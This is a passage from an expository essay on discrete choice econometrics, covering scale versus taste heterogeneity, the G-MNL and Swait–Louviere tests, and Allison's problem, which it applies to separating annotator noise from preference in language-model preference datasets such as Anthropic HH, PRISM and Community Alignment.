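Hess and Train extend the argument to other models by asking which correlations between weights each model allows. A single correlation can have several causes, some of which work against each other. In studies of appliance purchases, for example, people who respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond strongly to cheap financing. But people who dislike borrowing might prefer the rebate, which would lower the correlation. If differences in scale raise it and the analyst estimates a correlation of 0.3, the analyst cannot tell from the choices how much each cause contributed.

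A mixed logit with free correlations allows for all of these causes together. Most applications of G-MNL instead assume that the deviations η are independent of one another, so only λ can make the weights correlate. With ten features, a single parameter has to represent 45 correlations. According to Hess and Train, it will pick up whatever correlation the data contain, as far as one parameter can. A significant τ therefore shows that some of the weights are correlated, whatever the cause.

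Analysts can also let the deviations correlate. Hess and Train reply that G-MNL is then just another mixed logit, in which only the assumed shapes of the distributions distinguish scale from taste. If λ is lognormal and the tastes are normal, the estimated τ reflects whichever part of the variation is closer to lognormal.

They do describe one legitimate test. An analyst can estimate a mixed logit with free correlations and compare it with a version that allows only the correlations a common scale would produce. The individual weights must have the same distributions in both models, since otherwise a difference in fit could again come from the shapes of those distributions. If the restricted version fits about as well, the correlations are consistent with scale being their only source. This is a weak conclusion, because tests on small data sets often fail to reject a false restriction. Even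 a true restriction would not separate noise from taste, because it would hold whether people differed in how noisy they are or in how strong their preferences are across the board.

Another difficulty comes from the general leanings towards each option that appeared in the Tay–Sachs experiment, which economists call alternative-specific constants. When annotators compare two answers, the constant is a leaning towards the answer on the right, whatever it contains. Fiebig and colleagues found that letting λ multiply the constants often made the estimate of τ extremely large. Data sets typically include people who nearly always choose the same option, and the model can account for them with very large differences in λ. If an annotator always clicks on the right, a model with scaled constants could therefore give him a very high λ and make one of the most careless annotators look like one of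 the most precise.

Fiebig and colleagues therefore left the constants out of the scaling, reasoning that people are likely to disagree about the sign of such leanings. This is a sensible way to fit the data, but Hess and Train object that a true difference in noise would affect every part of an option's value, so a multiplier that leaves out the constants does not represent scale.

Latent class models instead sort people into a few types, each with its own taste weights. The weights can differ between types in any way, so one type can have weights of 0.5 and −0.3 while another has half those, 0.25 and −0.15. This allows for differences in scale without a separate scale parameter.

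Magidson and Vermunt proposed a version with separate classes for taste and scale, the scale-adjusted latent class model. Two taste classes and two scale classes make four groups, and within each taste class the noisier group's weights are the other group's multiplied by a constant. With two features, this model needs four weights and one scale ratio, whereas four unrestricted classes would need eight weights. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, write that such models effectively separate differences in preferences from differences in error variance. Hess and Train disagree, arguing that the scale parameter captures every cause that makes the weights within a class rise and fall together. Their argument seems right to the extent that the model cannot explain why two groups have proportional weights, though it can still be a compact way to find out that they do.

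Davis and colleagues show that people who choose at random can easily distort the result. They simulated 5,000 pairs of samples in which one sample had real preferences and the other chose randomly. An analyst who let the scale differ between the samples could wrongly conclude that both had the same preferences. If λ is close to zero, any taste weights will predict nearly random choices, so random choices are compatible with the other sample's preferences. In a survey of 318 people about ways to compensate for damage to marine wildlife, they identified 68 who appeared to have chosen at random. A developer who let the scale differ for careless annotators might report that they shared the majority's values and were only noisier, even though their votes contained no evidence about their values.

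### What the flexibility is good for

Economists have defended G-MNL in two different ways. Hess and Rose say that Greene and Hensher, who applied a version of it in 2010, interpreted its results as measuring scale and taste separately. The Danish example undermines this interpretation.

Fiebig and colleagues are more cautious than their model's name might suggest. In a footnote, they call it a common misconception that random-coefficient models and scale models are fundamentally different, since both specify how weights vary across people. They also say G-MNL allows a more flexible distribution of individual weights than the normal distribution. Hess and Rose accept this description but insist it is the only correct one.

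The extra flexibility does help in practice. In one of the pizza experiments, 328 participants made 32 choices each. Of the participants, 24 always chose the pizza with fresher ingredients and 27 always chose the cheaper one. Others chose so erratically that the mixed logit predicted their choices worse than a coin toss would have. A normal distribution of weights has few people at its extremes and, when there are several features, few people whose weights are all close to zero. G-MNL fits both groups better because a large λ can produce someone who almost always follows one feature, while a small λ can produce someone who barely responds to any of them.

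Fiebig and colleagues asked what would happen if one of two identical delivery services switched to fresh ingredients and charged $4 more. Under G-MNL, about 8% of people would become almost certain to choose that service and 5% almost certain not to, while 14% would remain close to indifferent. Under the mixed logit, essentially nobody would reach either extreme, and only 8% would remain close to indifferent. Both models predicted nearly the same total demand in every scenario the researchers tried.

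A developer could use such a model in the same way. If a language model started giving longer answers, an average of the annotators' weights might be enough to predict the overall vote, but it would not show whether most annotators were mildly annoyed or a few would now reject nearly every answer. G-MNL could estimate that better, with only two more parameters than the mixed logit. The prediction depends on θ alone, so the developer wouldn't need to know which annotators were noisy and which had weak preferences.

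These extreme patterns may partly come from how researchers collect the choices. Keane and Wasi (2013), in *The Structure of Consumer Taste Heterogeneity in Revealed vs. Stated Preference Data*, compared hypothetical choices of pizza delivery services with records of households' frozen pizza purchases in supermarkets. People who considered only one or two features, and people who chose almost at random, were much more common in the hypothetical data. Some of this contrast may come from the difference in products. Still, annotators' comparisons resemble the hypothetical task more than supermarket purchases, because annotators judge answers someone else selected and rarely experience the consequences of their choices.

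Later comparisons support the view that G-MNL's advantage comes from its flexible shape. Michael Keane and Nada Wasi tested six models in *Comparing Alternative Models of Heterogeneity in Consumer Choice Behavior* (2012). None was best everywhere, but three typically outperformed both the mixed logit with normal weights and the latent class model. The three were G-MNL, a model that combines several normal distributions, and a mixed logit that forces weights to have the sign economic theory predicts. The last two have no random scale, so a model can beat the normal mixed logit without one.

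Which model works best also varies between data sets. Keane and Wasi (2016) found this in *How to model consumer heterogeneity?* when they compared G-MNL with two rivals on three data sets. More recently, in *A generalised discrete mixture model to better capture preference heterogeneity*, Hancock and Buckell (2025) describe the mixed logit and the latent class model as the two main approaches in health economics and revisit a third, the discrete mixture model, which is similar to the latent class model.

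A better distribution would still describe θ, so an analyst needs information from outside the choices to learn about noise itself. Hess and Rose exempt from their objection models that explain scale by observed characteristics of the person or task, and models that estimate scale jointly with separate measurements. They warn that even in these models, a difference in taste can appear as a difference in scale.

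## How can differences in taste be tested when noise also differs?

An analyst can test whether annotators differ in taste without measuring noise separately. Because λ cannot change the ratios or signs of the weights, two groups that differ in either must differ in taste.

Suppose three groups compare answers that differ in accuracy, brevity and warmth, and an analyst has enough votes to estimate each group's θ = λβ precisely:

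| Group | Accuracy | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.15 |
| Students | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.15 |

Each of the crowdworkers' weights is half the specialists' weight, so the two groups make the same trade-offs and a difference in λ alone could explain the gap. The students' weights are as large as the crowdworkers', but two have the opposite sign because students prefer longer and warmer answers. A difference in λ can't explain this, since multiplying by a positive number can't turn 0.6 into −0.3.

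The groups would choose answer A at these rates if it were always one unit more accurate than B and also differed from B by one unit on brevity and warmth:

| Answer A is more accurate and | Specialists | Crowdworkers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| briefer and warmer | 82% | 68% | 61% |
| briefer but colder | 89% | 74% | 54% |
| longer but warmer | 57% | 54% | 74% |
| longer and colder | 71% | 61% | 68% |

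The crowdworkers and the students have the same four percentages in a different order. A developer who looked only at how lopsided the votes were would judge the two groups equally noisy, even though only the crowdworkers share the specialists' tastes.

### The Swait–Louviere test

Sampling error keeps two groups' estimated weights from being exactly proportional, even when their tastes are identical. Swait and Louviere's 1993 test checks whether the departure from proportionality is larger than chance would produce.

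The analyst first fits a separate logit model to each group and adds up the two log-likelihoods. The analyst then pools the votes and fits one set of weights to everybody, with the second group's weights all multiplied by a single free number, the relative scale. A simple way to find this number is to try many values, refit the pooled model at each, and keep the one that fits best. The test statistic is twice the difference between the summed log-likelihood of the separate models and the pooled model's log-likelihood. If both groups have the same tastes, adjusting the relative scale should be enough for the pooled model to fit both groups, and the statistic should be small.

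How small the statistic should be if tastes are the same depends on the degrees of freedom, which is the number of extra parameters in the separate models. With K features, the separate models have 2K weights in total, while the pooled model has K weights and one relative scale. The difference is 2K − (K + 1) = K − 1. Three features give two degrees of freedom, so if tastes are the same, the statistic will exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time. One feature gives zero degrees of freedom, so there is nothing to test, because a multiplier can reconcile any two weights of the same sign. Feit (2009), in *Extending the Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, likewise points out that differences in scale and taste can't be distinguished when each person has only one weight.

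The second test makes sense only if the analyst cannot reject equal tastes, because the relative scale multiplies weights that both groups share. If their weights differ, it is unclear what the relative scale measures. The test compares the pooled model with a simpler one that fixes the relative scale at 1. The simpler model has one fewer parameter, so the threshold is 3.84.

Suppose each group casts 250 votes on each of the four kinds of pair, in exactly the proportions above. For the specialists and crowdworkers, a relative scale of 0.5 fits perfectly, so the taste statistic is 0. With ordinary sampling error, it would average about 2. Forcing both groups to have the same scale then gives a statistic of about 38, so the analyst would conclude that the two groups share tastes but differ in scale.

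For the specialists and students, the taste statistic is about 70, so the analyst would reject equal tastes. The best pooled model gives the students a relative scale of 0.33, but each of their weights is half the size of the specialists' weight. The estimated scale therefore partly reflects the difference in taste. An analyst who skipped the first test might report that students want the same things as specialists but are three times as noisy.

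The basic test also assumes that votes are independent and that everyone within a group has the same tastes. If ten annotators cast all 1,000 of a group's votes, their personal tastes could make the group look different from another group even when the wider populations agree. Pooling votes also makes disagreement look like noise, so the crowdworkers' lower scale could mean that each of them is less consistent or that they disagree more with each other. Fitting a mixed logit to each group would help with both problems if each person cast several votes.

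### Ratios and signs

Before running a test, analysts often plot one group's weights against the other's. If the groups differ only in scale, the points fall near a straight line through the origin, and its slope is the relative scale. Plotting the crowdworkers' weights against the specialists' gives a line with slope 0.5. In the students' plot, the points for brevity and warmth fall where the two groups' weights have opposite signs.

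*Discrete choice experiment to investigate preferences for psychological intervention in cardiac rehabilitation* used such a plot to look for differences in scale and taste between groups. It then divided the other weights by the weight on cost to Britain's National Health Service, so that λ cancelled, and reported confidence intervals for the ratios.

A test on one ratio and a test on all the weights can reach opposite conclusions. *Comparison of Complete Combinatorial and Likelihood Ratio Test* (Ohdoko, 2008) compared how people around Kobe and Yokohama chose between condominium rooms described by six features, including price and air pollution. The separate models for each city had a combined log-likelihood of −1,309.41, and the pooled model with a relative scale had −1,367.88. The resulting Swait–Louviere statistic of 116.94 rejects equal tastes by a wide margin. Ohdoko then simulated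 many values of the ratio between the pollution and price weights for each city and compared every Kobe value with every Yokohama value. This test did not reject equal ratios (p = 0.338).

Ohdoko concludes that the Swait–Louviere test is too strict for deciding whether an estimate of the value of clean air can be carried from one city to the other, because only that one ratio has to match. That is reasonable. The two results are compatible, since residents of the two cities could agree on what cleaner air is worth while disagreeing about floor space or the walk to the station. But a failure to reject equal ratios may also mean that the estimates are too imprecise to reveal a difference.

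Noise makes ratios less precise, even though it doesn't bias them in large samples. In the example with 1,000 votes per group, the ratio of brevity to accuracy is 0.5 for both specialists and crowdworkers. Its standard error is about 0.06 for the specialists and 0.12 for the crowdworkers, because the crowdworkers' accuracy weight is closer to zero. Dividing by an even smaller weight makes the ratio less precise still. The crowdworkers' weight on warmth is −0.15 with a standard error of about 0.07, so their ratio of accuracy to warmth could plausibly be anything from −2 to −30. A developer should divide by the weight that is furthest from zero relative to its standard error, which is accuracy in this example.

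Opposite signs are easier to interpret if both weights are clearly different from zero. The students' weight on brevity is more than four standard errors below zero, and the specialists' is more than seven above zero. The reversal on warmth is less certain because the students' weight is only about two standard errors from zero.

### One annotator at a time

The same comparisons work between individuals if each person makes enough choices. In *Modeling the Choices of Individual Decision-Makers by Combining Efficient Choice Experiment Designs*, Louviere, Street and colleagues (2008) asked 12 students to rank the four flights in each of 16 sets by picking the best, the worst, and the better of the remaining two.

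The researchers expanded each ranking into the choices it implies. Four options can form 15 non-empty sets, including sets of one. A student who always follows her ranking would choose her favourite from eight of these sets, her second choice from four, her third from two and her last from one. The researchers used these counts as weights in a separate logit model for each student. They describe this as recovering the student's tastes "up to scale".

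The method does this well for ratios but poorly for noise. Louviere and colleagues include an invented traveller who ranks flights by fare alone and never makes a mistake. A person without noise should have an infinitely large θ, but this traveller's estimated utilities for neighbouring fares differ by only 0.69. That is the natural logarithm of 2, and it arises because the counts used in the estimate (8, 4, 2 and 1) halve at each step. The size of the weights therefore depends partly on how the researchers expanded the rankings. The expansion also adds no evidence, since each student made three decisions per set, not 15.

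The 12 students mostly agreed about fare, stops and travel time, but their weights on the type of plane, the food and the airline differed in sign. Louviere and colleagues interpret this as much greater variation in taste on those three features. However, none of these weights exceeded about 0.12 in absolute value, and they also found that each student responded to only two or three of the six features. Most of the differences in sign may therefore be estimation error. Predicting the students' first choices with individual models rather than a single model for everyone improved the log-likelihood by 24 units, which is not significant given that the individual models had 144 weights in total.

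A larger study of 560 people choosing pizzas or fruit juices showed that researchers can routinely fit such models with six or more features and 16 sets per person. But Louviere and colleagues warn against giving each person different options. Someone who happens to see more expensive options may appear more sensitive to price, which an analyst could mistake for a personal taste. If a developer plans to compare annotators' weights, those annotators should therefore judge the same pairs, or at least pairs with a similar mix of features.

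### Letting measured conditions change the noise

Instead of comparing separate groups, an analyst can let λ depend on something observed about the person or the task. This is the heteroscedastic logit, also called the heterogeneous choice model. It usually has the form

λ = exp(δz)

where z is the observed variable and δ measures its effect. The exponential keeps λ positive. No random scale enters the model, so it doesn't need to separate two unobserved distributions as G-MNL does.

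Let z be the number of pairs an annotator has already judged in a session, and suppose δ = −0.01. Her scale is 1 at the start and about 0.5 after 70 pairs. In the necklace pair, the annotator from the earlier example would choose the long answer 75% of the time if that pair came first and 63% of the time if it came after 70 others. A change in scale multiplies all her weights by the same factor, so with several features the analyst can check whether one multiplier is enough or some weights change more than others. The developer should present the pairs in random order, since otherwise the later ones might be harder.

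Researchers have used models of this kind to study how the design of a choice task affects noise. *Detecting dominancy and accounting for scale differences when using stated choice data* examines tasks in which one option is clearly better than the rest. A dominant option changes the scale and may bias the estimated weights, so the paper proposes a logit in which λ depends on how dominant the best option is. The study of pizzas and juices also found that individual weights varied more with five options per set than with three. Louviere and colleagues attribute this at least partly to noisier choices in the harder task.

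Characteristics of the person are harder to interpret. Feit analysed a survey about personal computers and found that older respondents had a lower λ on average, while self-described experts had a higher one. Experts may choose more consistently, but they may also care more about every feature of a computer, which would raise all of their weights in the same way.

Davis and colleagues describe heteroscedastic logit as suitable for groups with the same tastes but different error variances. The analyst still needs to establish that the groups meet this condition, and sociologists have argued for two decades about how to do that.

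### Allison's problem

In 1999, the sociologist Paul Allison compared how publications affected male and female assistant professors' chances of promotion. The estimated effect of each article was about twice as large for men. This gap could reflect discrimination, but Allison showed that it could also arise if articles mattered equally for everyone and unmeasured influences on promotion had twice the standard deviation among women, which would halve λ for women.

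Kuha and Mills (2017) replied that the problem is "largely chimerical". The usual derivation of a logit model assumes an unobserved continuous quantity, such as the committee's view of a candidate's merit, and the candidate is promoted once it passes a threshold. Allison's problem concerns the effect of articles on that hidden quantity. A researcher who only wants to know how articles affect the chance of promotion can read this directly from the model. That chance did rise more steeply for men.

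Tutz (2019), in *Modelling Heterogeneity*, accepts much of this but argues that Kuha and Mills concentrated on models with one explanatory variable, where a difference in noise is impossible to identify. For models with several variables, Tutz proposes fitting an ordinary logit that allows every weight to differ between the groups, then removing the differences that are not statistically significant. After removing at least one difference, the analyst can estimate a relative scale.

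Making only one weight equal across the two groups is not enough to test whether their tastes differ. The original model has 2K weights. Making one weight equal removes a parameter, but adding a relative scale brings the total back to 2K, and the new model fits exactly as well as the old one if that weight has the same sign in both groups. The analyst has assumed that tastes agree on one feature and used that feature to measure relative noise. Choosing a different feature would give a different estimate of the relative scale with the same fit.

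In Tutz's example, a survey on whether sport is important in life, the estimated difference in noise depends heavily on which effect is used as the yardstick. In the ordinary logit, the effect of age is 1.05 times as large for women as for men, but the effect of family size is only 0.43 times as large. Women would therefore be about as noisy as men if age were the yardstick, but more than twice as noisy if family size were. The three effects of marital status give even lower ratios, between 0.09 and 0.27.

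Tutz eventually removes all five differences, which leaves a model with a single relative scale of 0.62 for women. Comparing this model with the first is effectively the Swait–Louviere test. With five weights per group, the test should have four degrees of freedom, and the final model does have four fewer parameters. Tutz reports AIC values of 2,394.00 for the first model and 2,389.99 for the last, which give a test statistic of 3.99 (p = 0.41). The data are therefore compatible with a pure difference in scale. But the test failed to reject this even though the estimated ratios ranged from 0.09 to 1.05, so the result is weak evidence that men and women weigh the five variables in the same proportions.

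*Public preferences regarding data linkage for research* used the purpose of the research as a yardstick for comparing Scotland and Sweden. To let scale differ between the countries, the researchers had to assume that both placed the same weights on this attribute, which they chose because its estimated weights did not differ significantly. This choice is somewhat circular. If the estimated products λβ are similar and tastes are assumed equal, the estimated scales will tend to be similar too.

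Tutz argues that a common multiplier, even when it fits, need not represent noise. It could represent "distinctness", meaning how definite a person's preferences are. A promotion committee might have firmer opinions about male candidates than about female ones, which would produce Allison's result without any difference in unmeasured influences. In a second survey, about confidence in the German government, Tutz's estimates imply that women had 1.75 times the scale of men, the reverse of the result for sport. Two surveys are limited evidence, but the reversal fits poorly with the idea that the multiplier measures a general tendency of women to answer less carefully.

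Tutz therefore recommends treating the multiplier as something that modifies the effects of the other variables, without insisting on a cause. That is enough for predicting votes, but a developer who wants to exclude a group for carelessness has to know whether carelessness is the cause.

### When a variable changes both taste and noise

Some variables probably affect both taste and noise. Tired annotators, for example, may choose less consistently and become less willing to read long answers. Suppose the specialists' weights are (1.2, 0.6, −0.3) at the start of a session. By the end, their scale has halved and their taste for brevity has doubled, so their weights are (0.6, 0.6, −0.15).

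Given enough votes, the Swait–Louviere test can detect that the direction has changed, but it cannot show how much the noise has changed. An analyst who assumes that the taste for accuracy is constant will correctly conclude that λ halved and brevity became twice as important. If the analyst instead assumes that the taste for brevity is constant, the conclusion will be that annotators are as consistent as before but care half as much about accuracy and warmth. Both descriptions predict the same votes. If the analyst lets position in the session affect only λ, the model will attribute the change in taste to scale. Hess and Rose warned of this risk in models with observed causes of scale.

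Tastes for unmeasured features can have a similar effect. Hess and Train define scale heterogeneity as variation in how strongly people respond to factors outside the model relative to factors inside it. An outside factor can be a stable preference. Suppose an annotator has the same weights and λ as the specialists but also cares about humour, which the developer did not record. In each pair, one answer at random is funnier, which adds 2 to the difference in value or subtracts 2 from it. If the pairs differ on one recorded feature at a time, the developer will estimate her weights at about 0.55 for accuracy, 0.26 for brevity and −0.13 for warmth. All three are less than half the specialists' weights and in nearly the same proportions, so she will look like a noisy specialist, although her choices are no more random than theirs.

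## What do choice experiments record that language-model preference data lack?

An unrecorded taste, such as a liking for humour, causes less trouble in a choice experiment because the researcher writes the options. In the pizza delivery experiments that Fiebig and colleagues analysed, participants chose between services described by a short list of features, such as the price and whether the ingredients were fresh. They knew nothing else about either service, so the analyst's data included everything that could sway them except their own guesses.

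The researcher also decides how the features vary. In one of the pizza experiments, each participant compared 32 pairs of services, and each feature differed in only 16 of them. In a well-designed experiment, the cheaper pizza is also the fresher one about half the time, so the analyst can tell whether someone wants low prices or fresh ingredients. Each person also makes many choices relative to the number of features. In the designs behind Fiebig and colleagues' simulations, each person made 32 choices with five features in the screening study and 16 choices with eight features in the holiday study.

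Language-model preference data typically consist of a prompt, two or more free-text answers and a vote, with no list of the features on which the answers differ. A computer can count the words in each answer, but nobody has measured how warm or funny each answer is.

A reward model's features are unnamed numbers, and they may well capture humour, which a researcher's list of features could leave out. But GPT-3 has 12,288 of these numbers, according to Liu and colleagues, and 32 choices can't determine that many weights for one person.

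Named features wouldn't fully solve the problem, because features of natural text tend to vary together. Long answers, for example, usually cover more ground. If the differences in length and coverage have a correlation of 0.9, estimating an annotator's weight on each takes roughly five times as many votes as it would if the two varied independently, for the same precision.

### What public preference datasets contain

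*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset. Workers held open-ended conversations with a language model. At each step they picked the more helpful of two answers, or the more harmful one if their task was to provoke bad behaviour.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset in which people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India compare answers. In *DICES Dataset* (2023), people instead rate whether a chatbot's conversations are safe.

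These datasets, along with PRISM and MultiPref, differ greatly in how many people judge the same item:

| Dataset | What people judged | Votes on the same item | Collected besides the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | About 162,000 pairs of answers, in the workers' own conversations | Normally one | Strength of preference, but no demographic labels |
| PRISM | 68,371 answers, in the participants' own conversations | Normally one | Pseudonymous identifier, survey answers, written feedback |
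| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | At least ten for more than 2,500 sets of answers | Written reasons for 44% of judgments |
| MultiPref | About 10,000 pairs of answers | Four | Strength of preference, time taken |
| DICES | Safety of chatbot conversations | Many | Detailed demographics |

PRISM's 1,500 participants rated sets of answers at about 27,000 points in their conversations, an average of 18 each, similar to the 16 choices in the holiday experiment. But they wrote their own prompts, so they rarely judged the same answers as anyone else. Kirk and colleagues found some groups of nearly identical prompts, including one in which seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists, but even there the models generated answers separately for each conversation.

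When people choose their own topics, an analyst can mistake a difference in topic for a difference in taste. Older participants in PRISM talked about elections and travel more than younger participants, and the ranking of the models changed with the kind of conversation. If older people seemed to prefer cautious answers, the reason could be that they asked about elections more often. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that free choice of dialogue "complicates controlled experiments and limits statistical power".

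The same freedom makes noise hard to measure. Developers often check annotators by comparing their votes with researchers' own labels or with other annotators' votes on the same items. Bai and colleagues tried having workers review each other's conversations, but workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores because choosing between the answers was harder. An analyst who estimated λ directly from these scores would give such workers a low value because their questions were hard.

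Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of pairs. That rate alone doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from mistakes and how much from different preferences. Two people with identical preferences would agree about that often if each picked the answer they preferred 75% of the time, and so would two people who never made a mistake but wanted different answers on 37% of the pairs.

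Bai and colleagues also excluded comparisons in which the worker chose the weakest available strength of preference. This probably removed many close decisions, so the remaining votes may make the workers look more consistent than they were.

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) treats HH as relatively homogeneous because it has no demographic annotations. That is workable for comparing demographic groups, but people can disagree even if their age and education weren't recorded. At one stage, about 20 workers had produced about 80% of the HH data. An analyst who knew which worker cast each vote could estimate separate weights for these workers and see whether they wanted the same things.

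The Community Alignment and *HelpSteer3-Preference* datasets partly make up for the missing list of features by asking people to explain their choices. An explanation can reveal a feature that nobody thought to measure. But it doesn't show how much that feature mattered, and what people say they value may not match how they judge particular answers. PRISM participants rated the importance of various qualities before their conversations, and later rated the same qualities as reasons for choosing their favourite model. The two sets of ratings were weakly correlated, though Kirk and colleagues note that the conversations, the models or the design of the task could explain this.

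### Apparent noise can be a stable preference

Fiebig and colleagues note that the error in a logit model can represent tastes for unobserved features. They attribute to economists the view that choices look random only because the analyst doesn't know everything about the person and the options. On this view, someone who faces the same choice twice should choose the same way both times.

They doubt that this explains all the randomness. Participants in choice experiments sometimes pick A over B and later pick B over A, even though the only change is that A has improved. At least some of the error must therefore vary from one moment to the next.

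With text, much of the error could still be stable. An annotator reads the whole answer and may react to an anecdote or a patronising phrase that no one has listed as a feature. Suppose the long necklace answer suggests matching the metal to a wedding ring, and an annotator who has just divorced dislikes the suggestion. She would probably vote against that answer today and again next month, even if she usually likes long answers. This is a person-by-item preference, one person's stable reaction to one pair that the measured features don't explain. An analyst with only her first vote would count this preference as noise.

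Kirk and colleagues tried to predict PRISM ratings from easily measured features of the answers, such as length, line breaks, numbered lists and refusals, but together these explained only 6% of the variance. The regression left out most of what the answers said and ignored differences between participants and between models, so the other 94% isn't all noise or all person-by-item preference. An analyst who relied on these features alone would have a very large error term and know little about what it contained.

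We can split the value that annotator n places on answer A over answer B, in pair i on occasion t, into four parts:

vᵢ + ηₙ·dᵢ + cₙᵢ + eₙᵢₜ

The shared value, vᵢ, is the average person's preference for A over B, whatever the reason. The personal weights, ηₙ, are how far the annotator's weights on the measured features differ from the average, and dᵢ again lists the differences in those features. The person-by-item preference is cₙᵢ. Momentary noise, eₙᵢₜ, is the only part that changes each time the annotator sees the pair.

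Each part requires different data:

| Part | Example | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared value | Most people prefer the answer that covers more considerations | Votes from several people on the same pair |
| Personal weights | One annotator prefers shorter answers on many topics | Many pairs judged by the same person, with measured features that vary independently |
| Person-by-item preference | One annotator dislikes the remark about wedding rings | Repeated votes by the same person on the same pair, as well as the data above |
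| Momentary noise | One annotator misreads a line | The same repeated votes |

If each person judges each pair only once, cₙᵢ and eₙᵢₜ always appear as a sum. More annotators or more pairs would add more of these sums but no direct way to split them. An analyst could still separate the two terms by assuming that they follow different distributions, but the result would depend on that assumption, much as the G-MNL estimate of τ does.

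A second vote makes the difference visible. Suppose an annotator judges many pairs in which the first two parts cancel out, so that only her person-by-item preferences and momentary noise affect her choices. Suppose also that both follow bell curves centred on zero. The share of the unexplained variance that is stable determines how often her second vote will match her first:

| Stable share of the unexplained variance | Second vote matches the first |
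|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Half | 67% |
| Four fifths | 80% |
| All | 100% |

In every row she picks A half the time on her first pass, so her first votes alone look like coin tosses.

As with λ and β, repeated votes show only the size of the stable part relative to the momentary part. The developer should swap the positions of the answers on the second showing. Otherwise, someone who always picks the answer on the right would look perfectly consistent, and the analyst could mistake this habit for person-by-item preferences.

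No dataset in the earlier table was built mainly to make this four-part split. MultiPref and DICES have several votes per item, which helps estimate shared value. PRISM links many ratings to each participant, which helps estimate personal weights, though the features weren't designed to vary independently. Community Alignment offers some of both. Zhang, Milli and colleagues list overlap between annotators and many conversations per annotator among its five main design features, but not repeated judgments by the same person.

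Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building such checks into preference datasets, each of which requires different data. Repeating items in a later session can reveal non-attitudes, while rewording equivalent items can reveal preferences that people make up on the spot. Randomizing answer order can expose satisficing, or settling for an acceptable response to save effort. To find out whether people interpret a word like "helpful" differently, a developer needs information about the annotators and several items that test the same concept.

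Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency in the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets, but a developer who plans repeats in advance can choose which pairs to repeat and how long to wait before repeating them.

### Restoring designed features by rewriting answers

A developer can also make preference data more like a choice experiment by controlling how the answers differ, most simply by holding a feature roughly constant. Kirk and colleagues told the models in PRISM to use no more than 50 words, partly so that length wouldn't distort the ratings. The limit reduces that distortion, but the ratings then contain little information about who would prefer a much longer answer.

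The answers in a pair may also not differ on something people care about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers only secular answers, dᵢ is zero on that feature for every pair, and we cannot learn how much anyone cares about it, however many votes we collect.

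Sets of answers sampled from one model often seem to leave out some values. Researchers tested 21 language models on everyday prompts, sampling four answers at a time from a single model. On average, only 15% of these sets contained an answer that expressed traditional values, such as religious belief, and 30% contained one that expressed "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They used this second method to create Community Alignment.

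Asking for diverse answers widens the range of a feature but doesn't isolate it. A religious answer to a grieving person may also be warmer and longer than a secular one, so a vote for it could reflect any of these differences.

For a separate survey of 15,000 people, Zhang, Milli and colleagues wrote 60 prompts and used a model to produce three answers to each, which they curated by hand. Two answers expressed opposite ends of a value dimension, such as traditional versus secular, and the third was balanced. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and chose among these three answers and an ordinary answer from a Llama model. Of the datasets discussed here, this is the closest to a choice experiment, because the researchers decided in advance which feature would vary and many people judged the same answers.

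The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 along its value dimension, leaving out choices of the ordinary answer, and averaged each participant's scores. They found substantial differences between people in all five countries, but momentary noise would also spread the scores out. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two dimensions in their main analysis, so if these were evenly divided, a participant saw about seven prompts on each. The scores of people who picked at random from the three prepared answers would average 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so some would appear to hold distinctly traditional or secular values. An analyst could check for this by testing whether participants' scores on half of the prompts predict their scores on the other half, since real differences in values would carry over and momentary noise wouldn't.

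Controlled rewrites go further by changing one named feature of an answer while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For the necklace prompt, a developer could prepare four versions of the same answer:

| | About 100 words | About 300 words |
|---|---|---|
| Two considerations | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Six considerations | Version 3 | Version 4 |

An annotator's choice between versions 1 and 2 shows how she responds to length when coverage is fixed, and her choice between versions 1 and 3 shows how she responds to coverage when length is fixed. Choosing between versions 1 and 4 makes her trade one against the other. With several prompts and enough votes, the analyst can estimate the ratio of her weights on length and coverage without relying on the mixture of the two that a language model produces.

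Rewrites also reduce the effect of person-by-item preferences. If both versions contain the remark about wedding rings, an annotator's dislike of it lowers the value of both and largely cancels out. For the annotator in the earlier example who cared about humour, giving both answers the same jokes would raise her estimated weight on accuracy from about 0.55 back to 1.2. So if annotators choose much more consistently between rewrites than between ordinary answers with the same measured differences, some of their apparent noise on the ordinary pairs was probably a reaction to unmeasured features.

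Bai and colleagues collected similar data for a different purpose. Late in the project, they let some workers edit one of the model's answers and recorded the edited version as preferred to the original. These pairs are realistic and closely matched, but each worker decided what to change, so no feature varied by design. The researchers also assumed that the edit was better instead of asking anyone to choose between the two versions.

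Controlling how answers differ makes a study less realistic in several ways. Changing one feature often changes another. For example, shortening an answer may remove its caveats and make it sound more confident. A developer can ask separate raters to check for such side effects, but this check is imperfect too. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues had GPT-4o judge which of their prepared answers better expressed a given value, it matched their labels 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the value dimension. Either the model sometimes misjudged the answers or some answers didn't express the intended value clearly.

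Some combinations are also unnatural. Two considerations stretched over 300 words will probably read as padding, so an annotator may reject version 2 even if she usually enjoys long answers. This is less of a problem in choice experiments about pizza, where almost any price can go with almost any topping.

An annotator who sees two nearly identical texts may guess which feature the developer is testing and pay more attention to it than usual. Rewrites could therefore encourage annotators to consider only one or two features, a shortcut that Keane and Wasi found to be common in hypothetical choices. If a rewrite changes only the length, the annotator would appear to care more about length than she does when she reads ordinary answers.

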